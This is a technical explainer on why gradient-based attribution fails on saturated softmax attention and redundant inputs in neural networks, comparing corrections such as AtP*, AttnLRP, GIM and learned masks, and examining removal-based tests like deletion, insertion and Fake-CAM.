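A transformer keeps a vector for each token of the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step that copies information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it can read from. This gives a list of attention scores a1, a2 and so on. Softmax turns the scores into attention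 weights s1, s2 and so on, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

o = s1·v1 + s2·v2 + …

The backward pass sends gradient through this formula by two routes. One goes through the values and tracks what information the head copied, and gradient flows along it wherever the attention weight is large. The other goes through the queries and keys, tracks why the head copied from that position, and must pass through the softmax.

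The second route matters in a common test sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Suppose a head copies "Mary" because "John" already appears twice. The route through the values gives credit to "Mary", but the second "John" can get credit from this head only through the queries and keys. If the softmax blocks that route, the heatmap shows which name the head copied but not why it copied that name.

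### Two ways to lose the gradient

Let z be the traced logit and gk its derivative with respect to attention weight k. By the softmax derivative, raising score aj slightly raises sj at the rate sj·(1 − sj) and lowers every other weight sk at the rate sj·sk. The chain rule gives

∂z/∂aj = gj · sj · (1 − sj) − sum over the other positions k of gk · sj · sk

Since the weights add up to 1, 1 − sj is the sum of the other weights, so

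∂z/∂aj = sj · sum over the other positions k of sk · (gj − gk)

This derivative can be close to zero for a score that matters a great deal, and it happens in two situations.

In a saturated attention head, one position takes nearly all the weight. The other weights are close to zero, so the derivative of the output with respect to the leading score is tiny. Suppose two positions have scores of 10 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the derivative for the leading score is 0.000045. If that slope stayed constant, lowering the score from 10 to 0 would reduce the output by about 0.0005, but the output actually falls from about 1 to 0.5.

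In the other situation, several positions share the weight and carry the same information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. Their example has weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values of (1, 1, 0). Removing a score means that its position gets no weight, and softmax passes the weight on to the positions that remain:

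| Scores removed | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The derivative for the first score is 0.5 · (0.5 · (1 − 1) + 0 · (1 − 0)) = 0, and the derivative for the second is zero for the same reason. This is the same redundancy as in min(1, x1 + x2), and it can occur in an attention head even when no single position gets nearly all the attention.

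Real softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the derivative is small but not zero. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the derivative for each leading score is 0.0017. Lowering one leading score to 0 reduces the output by only 0.003, while lowering both reduces it by 0.33, fifty times the sum of the separate effects. If all three positions had the same value, a gradient of zero would be correct even for joint changes, because redistributing the weight could not change the output.

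Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in trained language models. They took the 1 per cent of attention weights with the largest products gj · sj and kept the cases where at least two positions had a weight above 0.01. They counted a case as self-repair if the derivatives gk at those positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The thresholds are arbitrary, so the counts show that self-repair is common but give little indication of how much of a typical heatmap it distorts.

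### Recomputing the softmax after a change

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already run into saturated attention while scoring the internal components of language models. The direct way to score a component is activation patching, which replaces the component's value with its value on a different prompt, then reruns the model to see how the output changes. This takes one forward pass per component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to test for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

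Attribution patching estimates all these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies each component's change between the two prompts by the output's derivative with respect to that component. This is like gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline, and it fails on plateaus for the same reason. Kramár and colleagues compared the estimated and true rankings of components in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The estimates ranked many important queries and keys far too low, including a large number whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot.

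Their correction, which is part of a method called AtP*, replaces the derivative of the softmax with an actual recalculation:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. For each query or key, put in its value from the other prompt and recompute that head's attention weights.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the derivative gk and add up the results.

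In the example with scores of 10 and 0, suppose a new key lowers the leading score to 0. The weights change by −0.5 and +0.5, and the derivatives are 1 and 0, so the estimate is exactly right at −0.5, whereas the slope alone gave −0.0005. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes, and in Pythia-12B it removed most of the false negatives among the attention components.

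The correction is exact, but it does not solve the problem of self-repair. With attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, replacing one of the high-scoring keys still gives an effect of −0.003, because attention shifts to the other high-scoring position. That value is correct for the single key but misleading about the pair. The correction also covers only the step from a query or key to the attention weights of its own head. The attribution score for an input word, or for a component in an early layer, still comes from ordinary derivatives through every later softmax.

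The full method also corrects for cases where a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then make an important component look irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates, which takes an extra backward pass per layer. They use the final ranking only to decide which components to patch directly, and they patch random groups of the remaining components to check for anything the ranking missed.

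*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a more selective procedure. It scores all attention heads with attribution patching, uses a reliability score to flag doubtful estimates, and corrects those with a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes. On a wide plateau, though, the curvature is about as small as the slope. For the scores of 10 and 0, a second-order estimate at that point would be about −0.003, still far from −0.5.

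### Constant weights and relevance rules

Another remedy avoids the softmax. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons why gradients explain transformers unreliably. Its version of layer-wise relevance propagation treats the attention weights as constants, which makes the head's output a weighted sum of the values. In the example with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the first two positions each correctly get a score of 0.5. But no relevance passes back through the queries and keys, so the second "John" gets no credit from the head that copies "Mary".

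Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted to keep that route open. Their method splits relevance equally at the products of queries and keys and of weights and values, and it holds normalisers constant, as RelP does. For the softmax, if Rk is the relevance that arrives at attention weight k, the relevance of score j is

aj · (Rj − sj · sum over all positions k of Rk)

When the relevance of a weight is its value times its derivative, Rk = sk · gk, this becomes

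aj · sj · sum over the other positions k of sk · (gj − gk)

That is the score multiplied by its ordinary derivative, so the rule loses the signal in the same two situations as the plain gradient. Any improvement from AttnLRP must come from its other rules.

The improvement is large. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two output curves. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, they checked how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the passage that answered a question.

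| | LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

All four methods traced the output before the final softmax, so output saturation cannot explain why gradient times input did so badly.

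*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* reaches a different conclusion about BERT, an older and smaller language model. The researchers masked one token at a time and compared the change in the logit with each method's scores. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Switching off the softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers, so the researchers identify that rule as a major source of error.

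Some of the conflict comes from how the methods were scored. Masking one token at a time measures individual effects, which are close to zero for redundant tokens. When the same researchers removed tokens cumulatively from the short sentences, AttnLRP scored slightly better than constant weights, 0.83 against 0.79. On the full-length reviews, constant weights scored better on that measure too, 6.75 against 6.36. Passing relevance through the softmax clearly helped in the larger models that Achtibat and colleagues tested, but it isn't a safe choice for every transformer.

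### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate what would happen if several attention scores changed together. They compare self-repair to computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either bullet is fatal, the prisoner still dies when one soldier is held back, which wrongly suggests that neither is responsible. GIM doesn't change the forward pass, so the model's output stays the same. It makes three changes to the backward pass.

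The first concerns the softmax. Before computing its derivative, the program divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the weights. This replaces each weight by its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1, so large weights shrink and small ones grow. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the product that determines the derivative for each leading score rises from 0.0017 to 0.019. Using that derivative to predict the effect of lowering both scores to 0 gives a fall of 0.19. The true fall is 0.33, and the ordinary gradient predicts 0.017. (If the program also differentiates the division by 2, the prediction is 0.09.)

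Raising the temperature also helps when one position dominates, but in both situations it only shifts where the plateau begins. With scores of 10, 10 and 0, the product is back down to 0.0017.

GIM also freezes layer normalisation by treating the divisor as a constant, as RelP and AttnLRP do. Edin and colleagues describe unfrozen normalisation as another kind of self-repair. Removing a component shortens the vector, so the normaliser divides by a smaller number and amplifies the remaining components.

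The last change halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose an input of 3 enters a query with a weight of 4 and a key with a weight of 5. The query is 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would make the product zero, so the input's contribution is 180. The product rule gives a gradient of 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying by the input gives 360. This estimate is twice the actual contribution because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key, so halving the gradient corrects it.

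GIM applies the halving to the products of queries and keys, of attention weights and values, and of the gates and values in the network's other layers. Edin and colleagues admit this is crude. For example, if only the query depended on the input, the ordinary estimate of 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 would already be correct, and halving it would give 90.

### How GIM performs

Edin and colleagues first tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well a method finds a circuit, the set of a model's connections that produces a given behaviour. The tasks include completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, simple arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks the model's connections. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, replaces the rest with their values from an altered prompt, and measures what fraction of the right answer's lead over a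 wrong one remains. It repeats this for subsets ranging from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. The score can exceed 1, because leaving out connections that favour the wrong answer can make the lead larger than in the full model.

Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients, 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.27 for a random ranking. GIM had the best result on ten of the eleven combinations of task and model. Direct patching, which measures the exact effect of replacing each connection on its own, took too much computation for the larger models. It scored 2.30 on GPT-2, just above GIM's 2.24, but on the two Qwen-2.5 tasks it scored 1.21 and 0.85, while GIM scored 2.02 and 2.47. The exact effects of individual connections can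 therefore be a worse guide to a circuit than approximate joint effects.

The benchmark's other measure is how closely the subset reproduces the full model's behaviour. GIM tied with integrated gradients on this measure at 0.07, where 0 is perfect. Edin and colleagues object that it penalises a method when it finds connections that work against the answer. But the tie matters as much as GIM's lead to a user who wants to know how the model arrives at its actual output, rather than how to increase the right answer's margin.

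Their second test scored input tokens for seven models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families on six datasets, with between 199 and 300 texts each. The datasets covered yes-or-no questions, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. Comprehensiveness is the average relative fall in the output as the highest-scored tokens give way to blanks, and sufficiency is the same for the lowest-scored tokens. AttnLRP was not available for Gemma. Averaging the published results over the other five models and all six datasets gives this:

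| | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

GIM and AttnLRP are far ahead of the older methods and almost level with each other, though AttnLRP leaves the softmax derivative as it is. This raises the question of how much the temperature contributes. Edin and colleagues removed each of GIM's changes in turn, using five models, this time including the smaller Gemma. The averages over all six datasets are:

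| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the raised temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halved products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Most of GIM's advantage comes from halving the products and freezing the normalisers. Raising the temperature, the only change aimed at saturated attention, adds very little on average but matters in some cases. For Qwen-2.5 3B on hate speech, removing it worsened sufficiency from 0.51 to 0.91. It is unreliable without the other two changes. When added to ordinary gradient times input on the yes-or-no questions, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.35 in the smallest LLaMA model but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.25 in the next larger one.

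The exact temperature hardly matters either. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 based on results for one Gemma model on two of the six datasets. They report that very high temperatures make the scores worse, but on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, comprehensiveness in the smallest LLaMA model was 0.60 at a temperature of 1, 0.62 at 2 and 0.60 at 100.

### A gradient of a different function

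One can object that a derivative taken at a changed temperature does not describe the model. The model runs its softmax at a temperature of 1, so GIM's scores combine the real network's activations with derivatives taken at a different temperature. These scores are not the model's sensitivities, and they need not add up to a change in its output. They also depend on how the network computes its function. With two positions, a softmax gives the same weights as a sigmoid of the difference between the attention scores, but GIM would change the derivative of the softmax and not that of the sigmoid.

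The mismatch can be large in long texts. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and spreads the rest over 999 others, at 0.0001 each. After the square roots and the rescaling, the leading token has a weight of about 0.09 and the others share the remaining 0.91. The backward pass then treats the head's output as coming mostly from tokens that together had only 0.1 of the original weight.

Edin and colleagues offer the modified derivative as an estimate of what happens when several attention scores change together. To test it, they took the self-repair cases they had found, removed the two largest attention scores together, and compared the effect with the estimates from the modified and ordinary derivatives. The modified derivative was closer in the LLaMA model they show in detail and in others. This is the right kind of evidence, because a score that is not a derivative of the model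 can only be justified by how well it predicts something the model does.

This evidence supports a narrower claim than the general use of GIM requires, though. The researchers chose cases in which the positions were nearly interchangeable, where theory already predicts that the ordinary gradient fails. GIM raises the temperature in every head, including those where each position contributes something different and the ordinary gradient may be accurate. Edin and colleagues call their solution naive because it assumes that a change to the input always affects all the interacting scores. They say that if the change would affect only one, the individual effect is the right quantity to estimate. A user who needs the scores to describe the model as it is can leave out the temperature adjustment with almost no loss on average.

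### Learned masks

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the scores instead of correcting the gradient. Every component of the model starts with a score of zero. Each training step picks a random number k and turns the scores into a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to k. The model then runs with each component's value blended with its value from an altered prompt, so components with a high mask value keep most of their original value. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer's lead.

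This method deals with redundancy more directly than raising the temperature does. Each step changes many components at once, so when both members of a redundant pair are largely replaced, the output falls and the gradient for each of them comes back. Arora and colleagues prove that with plain gradient descent, the first step gives, on average, a weighted version of integrated gradients with the mean subtracted.

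They compared methods on the same benchmark that Edin and colleagues used, but ranked whole attention heads and layers instead of connections. The averages on the validation data were:

| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 |
| RelP, which holds attention weights constant | 0.72 |
| RelP with an ordinary backward pass through attention | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
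| GIM | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Older learned masks (Node Pruning and DBM) | 1.35 and 1.48 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

Matryoshka attribution beat GIM on the test data for all twelve combinations of task and model, by 0.75 on average. Training took 500 backward passes per task, within the 100 to 1,000 that the one-pass gradient methods used. A version with learning switched off scored 1.33, so the gain came from the training.

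The table also suggests that raising the temperature adds little. Including the route through the queries and keys raised RelP only from 0.72 to 0.85. AttnLRP, which also halves the products in attention, reached 1.32, and GIM, which raises the temperature, did no better. This agrees with the results Edin and colleagues got when they removed the raised temperature. Arora and colleagues also found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with the learned scores mainly about the layers between the attention layers, and much less about the attention heads. Saturated attention may contribute to those errors, since the gradient of any early layer passes through later heads, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

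The learned scores have an advantage in this comparison because training optimises the quantity that the benchmark measures. Arora and colleagues point out that large subsets dominate the area under the curve and that the area has no upper limit. They therefore added a measure that gives more weight to small subsets and records only whether the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one. On that measure, Matryoshka attribution scored 0.48, integrated gradients 0.47 and GIM 0.42.

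Unlike a heatmap, a learned mask also gives one ranking for a whole task, based on hundreds of pairs of prompts. It can show which heads a model uses to complete sentences about Mary and John, but not why the model chose a particular word in a particular text. Arora and colleagues suggest training a second model to produce scores for individual prompts, but leave this to future work.

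## Removing inputs: an alternative to gradients and a test of them

Matryoshka attribution learns its scores by replacing parts of a model and observing the effect. A program can similarly test the input without gradients by removing part of it, running the network again and measuring how the output changes. Removal is also a popular test of gradient scores, because deleting the highest-scored pixels should change the output if those pixels matter. Redundancy and extreme confidence also cause problems for both uses of removal.

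### Occlusion

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image networks in 2014, scores each input by how far the output falls when a baseline value replaces it:

score of input i = F(x) − F(x with xi replaced by bi)

Removing an input works on a plateau as long as a single input is responsible. For the small classifier at (5, 0, 1), removing the stripes lowers the tiger's probability from 0.99994 to 0.42, so stripes score 0.58. They get the same score at (60, 0, 1), where every gradient of the probability rounds to zero, and when the stripe detector has reached its maximum. Removing the stripes entirely is a large enough change to leave the plateau.

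A single pixel rarely matters in a photograph, so programs usually slide a blank square across the picture. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele moved a 16-by-16-pixel square across 448-by-448-pixel images, 8 pixels at a time. Each heatmap takes about 3,000 forward passes this way, while the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. The size of the square also affects the result. If a tiger has stripes on its flank and its tail, a small square hides only one of these areas at a time.

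### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but compute the weights without gradients. They object to gradients because of plateaus and because a large Grad-CAM weight need not mean a large effect. They masked one photograph with each of three feature maps. The map covering the animal's head had the highest Grad-CAM weight but raised the class's score the least.

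Score-CAM has four steps:

1. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the image by the map, so that only the regions where the map is active stay visible, and run the network.
3. Subtract the class's score for a baseline image from its score for the masked image.
4. Turn these differences into weights with a softmax over the feature maps, add up the maps with these weights and keep the positive part.

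The published algorithm applies the softmax to logits, so a map that scores 5 higher than another gets about 148 times its weight, and a few maps can dominate the result. The weights are always positive, so the method cannot show evidence against a class. Wang and colleagues found the softmax useful in a photograph of a dog and a cat, where it narrowed the map for "tiger cat" from both animals to only the cat.

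Score-CAM needs a forward pass for every feature map, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. Cai reports that Score-CAM took more than 32 hours on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes. That is about 2.3 seconds per image compared with 0.04. The difference hardly matters to a doctor looking at one X-ray, but it makes Score-CAM too slow for many large studies.

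### One input at a time or several together

As min(1, x1 + x2) has already shown, removing one input at a time fails on redundancy just as gradients do. At (1, 1), the output depends on which inputs remain:

| Inputs kept | Output |
|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x1 only | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Occlusion therefore gives both inputs a score of zero. Adding each input to the baseline on its own would instead give each a score of 1. Score-CAM works roughly this way, so a redundant pattern can still get a high weight. But this method fails when both inputs are necessary. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 1), neither input raises the output by itself, although removing either one would lower it from 1 to 0.

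Removing both inputs of min(1, x1 + x2) at once reveals their joint effect of 1, but it is hard to know which inputs to remove together. An image divided into 14 by 14 regions has 19,110 pairs of regions and over 1.2 million triples. Testing only pairs would miss a group of three regions in which any one can replace the other two.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this choice by averaging the change in output when an input is added, over all orders in which the inputs can be added. Sundararajan and colleagues compared this average with integrated gradients. In min(1, x1 + x2), whichever input is added first raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5.

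Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, but they can divide the credit differently. The Shapley value compares outputs only with inputs present or absent, not at intermediate values. For min(1, 2·x1 + x2) at (1, 1), it gives each input 0.5 because either one alone brings the output to 1, whereas integrated gradients gives x1 0.67 and x2 0.33.

As Cai notes, an exact calculation takes on the order of 2ⁿ forward passes for n inputs. That is about a million for 20 inputs and 10⁵⁹ for 196 image regions. Programs therefore estimate the average from a sample, but 1,000 random orders of 196 regions would still take about 196,000 passes. The result depends on the baseline, as it does with integrated gradients.

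Trained models can contain substantial redundancy. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) describes a group of components in transformers trained to sort. Removing one reduced accuracy by 3.1 per cent on average, but removing them all reduced it by 43.8 per cent. Their gradient scores were high, so redundancy does not always make gradients vanish. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with prompts that contained overlapping passages. Under removal, nearly all the credit went to the question, because it had no substitute in the prompt, while the passages could stand in for one another.

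Whether a redundant input should score zero depends on what the user wants to know. *MCIR* (2026) measures how much a feature adds to what related features already provide, so a copy adds nothing. If the method compares each of two identical features with the other, both score zero, and the data cannot show which one is the original. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers teams of AI agents in which every agent has a clone. Removing agents one at a time gives them all zero credit, and the paper argues that clones should instead share the credit equally. An engineer looking for parts to delete needs a measure of what each part adds, while a doctor who wants to know what supports a diagnosis needs redundant inputs to share the credit.

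### Turning removal into a test

A deletion curve shows the class's probability as a program removes pixels from the highest-scored to the lowest. If the heatmap is good, the probability falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve shows the probability as the program adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Walker and colleagues used this area, called the insertion score, to compare path methods.

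Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Edin and colleagues used to test GIM, in their simplest form need only a fixed number k of the highest-scored inputs instead of a whole curve:

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without the top k inputs)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(only the top k inputs)

Researchers often average both measures over several values of k or divide them by F(x). *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the first measure "sensitivity", which is easy to confuse with the derivative.

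The order of removal matters when inputs are redundant. Suppose that a function of four inputs equals min(1, x1 + x2), so it ignores x3 and x4, and that all four inputs are 1. One map credits x1 and x2 equally, and another credits only x1 and happens to rank x2 last.

| Output after removing | 0 inputs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first, both credited | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
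| Highest first, only x1 credited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest first, both credited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest first, only x1 credited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the highest-scored inputs first penalises the second map, even though x1 alone is enough to produce the output. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) therefore prefer to remove the lowest-scored inputs first. But the last two rows show that this test does not distinguish a map that marks all the redundant evidence from one that marks only enough of it to produce the output.

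A neural network cannot skip an input, so a removed input has to be replaced with something. The replacement can carry information of its own, as when a blank area has the outline of the missing object. One response is to train a new network on altered images, so that blanks are familiar. But this tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains, and the new network can learn to identify objects from the outlines.

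### Confidence flattens the test too

Removal tests usually measure a probability, which hardly moves near 1. Suppose an image has 100 patches. Each of 25 patches raises the log-odds of the correct class by 1, the other 75 have no effect, and the log-odds is −5 when every patch is blank. The full image then has a log-odds of 20. If a perfect heatmap ranks the 25 useful patches first, deletion gives these results:

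| Useful patches removed | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.999999998 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 25 | −5 | 0.007 |

With k = 15, this perfect map has a comprehensiveness of only 0.007. A worthless map that ranked 15 irrelevant patches first would score 0, so the test barely separates the two. Insertion is instead insensitive to patches restored late, because the probability reaches 0.993 once ten useful patches are back. A map that ranked only those ten highly would score almost as well as one that ranked all 25 highly.

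An equally perfect map of a less certain image would score much better on deletion. If the image has only ten useful patches, the probability starts at 0.993 and falls to 0.5 after five are removed. Comparing several methods on the same images is still fair, although confident images contribute little. Comparisons between networks, however, partly measure how confident the networks are.

Measuring a logit would remove the flattening but bring back the shift objection. In the shifted version of the small classifier, where zA = x3, removing the stripes leaves the tiger's logit at 1 and removing the fur lowers it to 0. A heatmap that highlights only the fur would therefore pass a test based on the logit. Yet removing the stripes cuts the tiger's probability to 0.42, as in the original classifier.

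Srinivas and Fleuret reach the same conclusion by interpreting logits as estimates of how typical an image is of its class. The change in a logit is then the logarithm of the ratio between the estimates for the altered and original images. The test therefore measures whether the altered image still looks typical, which need not affect the classification. They recommend always reporting the change in probability or accuracy in removal tests.

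Their advice protects against the shift but does not prevent the flattening, and accuracy responds even less than probability does. In the example with 25 useful patches and two classes, the label cannot change until 20 patches are removed. The log-odds avoids both problems, and removing the stripes lowers it by 10 in both versions of the classifier. However, it has no upper limit, so a few extremely confident images can dominate an average. Reporting the median change in log-odds alongside the probability would make a removal test informative at every level of confidence.

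### Maps that pass without explaining anything

Two of the measures in Cai's comparison of ReST have the standard names average drop (how far the class's probability falls when only the highlighted parts stay visible) and average increase (how often it rises). Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed how little these measures can mean. Their Fake-CAM gives every pixel a value of 1 except the top left one, which gets 0. It ignores both the network and the image, yet it had better results than every real method they tested on ResNet-50:

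| | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 |

Changing one corner pixel leaves the probability almost the same, so the average drop is close to zero. The tiny change is upward about half the time, and average increase counts every rise, however small. Deletion detects Fake-CAM because it depends on the order of the pixels. Insertion is less reliable, since on VGG-16 it gave Fake-CAM a score of 35.70, well above Grad-CAM's 19.56.

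This weakens some of the evidence for Score-CAM. Wang and colleagues reported an average drop of 31.5 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for Grad-CAM. They blanked out half of each image, which stops a map like Fake-CAM from exploiting the metric. But Score-CAM chooses its weights by how high the class's score stays after masking, which is close to what average drop measures. Its lead on deletion and insertion is better evidence.

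To penalise Fake-CAM, Poppi and colleagues combined average drop with coherency and complexity in a score that Cai later used for ReST. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) showed that a nearly uniform map can do well on this score too. Their HalfCAM gives every pixel a value of 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Because the map never changes, it is perfectly coherent, and its complexity is only 0.5. With an average drop of 10 per cent, its combined score would be 0.73, close to the 0.76 to 0.78 that Cai found for real maps.

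Saturation inside the network, which makes gradients misleading, can also make HalfCAM's uninformative heatmap look faithful. Multiplying an image by HalfCAM halves its brightness, and in the dimming experiment by Sundararajan and colleagues, the network's probability stayed near its full value for most photographs until brightness fell to about 20 per cent.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested which measures of attribution quality to trust by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded cartoon backgrounds. Every shape appeared on the same kind of background, so a network could not use the background to identify the shape. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, and the researchers treated the shape's pixels as the correct attribution. Of the measures tested across ten attribution methods, average drop agreed least with this correct attribution.

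A measure called ROAD did better. It compares the effect of removing the highest-scored pixels with that of removing the lowest-scored, and fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels. The researchers' own measure, ARCC, which combines ROAD with coherency and complexity, did best. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients scored higher on ARCC than gradient times input for all four networks, for example 0.44 against 0.33 on VGG11 and 0.17 against 0.14 on a small transformer.

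The correct map in this experiment is partly an assumption, because a network might recognise a square from just two of its corners. An accurate map would then leave out most of the shape.

### Hand-built networks with adjustable saturation

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) avoided this uncertainty by setting every weight by hand. An LSTM reads symbols one at a time and uses gates to control what it keeps in memory. One of Hao's networks checks whether a string contains an "a" followed at any distance by a "b", or one of three similar pairs. It counts letters in steps of tanh(u), which levels off at 1 as u grows, so raising u saturates the network without changing its answers.

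In the string "accb", only the "a" and the "b" matter. At u = 8, gradient times input gave a blank map, while integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at u = 64. Hao traced logits, so these results did not involve the final softmax. The slope of tanh at 8 is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, and Hao drew any score within 10⁻⁵ of zero as blank. Rescaling might therefore reveal scores in some of these blank maps.

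Non-zero scores could still be wrong. As u rose, integrated gradients gave less credit to the "a" and more to the "b", although the string needs both. The networks with u = 8 and u = 64 count whole letters in almost identical steps, but integrated gradients also runs them on fractions of letters. For 5 per cent of a letter, the step is tanh(0.4) = 0.38 when u = 8 and tanh(3.2) = 0.997 when u = 64. Two networks that give the same answer for every real string can therefore get different maps.

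A second network decides whether a string has more "a"s than "b"s, using a counter that goes up for one letter and down for the other. Layer-wise relevance propagation shares out relevance in proportion to the values that units hold, so a counter at zero blocks it. Hao varied how firmly the gates preserved the count and tested 1,000 strings, each with at least one opening stretch in which the two letters were equally common. The table shows how often such stretches got no relevance at all:

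| Gate setting m | Accuracy (%) | Blank opening stretches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| 9 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The explanation fails more often as the network becomes more exact. With weaker gates, the memory leaks slightly and the counter stops just short of zero, which lets relevance pass.

As expected, occlusion failed when inputs were redundant. In "aacb", it gave both "a"s a score of zero, because when either is removed, the other can still form a pair with the "b".

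Hao also ran a removal test on 100 strings, deleting the highest-scored letter and recomputing the scores until no listed pair remained. Any shorter string is still a valid input, so the usual objection that removal creates unnatural inputs doesn't apply. Hao repeated the test on a network that gives the same answers by stepping through a fixed set of states instead of counting. The figures are the percentage of each string that had to be deleted, so lower is better.

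| | Counting network | State-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Integrated gradients was close to perfect on one network and no better than chance on the other. A user who doesn't know how a trained network computes its answer cannot tell in advance which result to expect.

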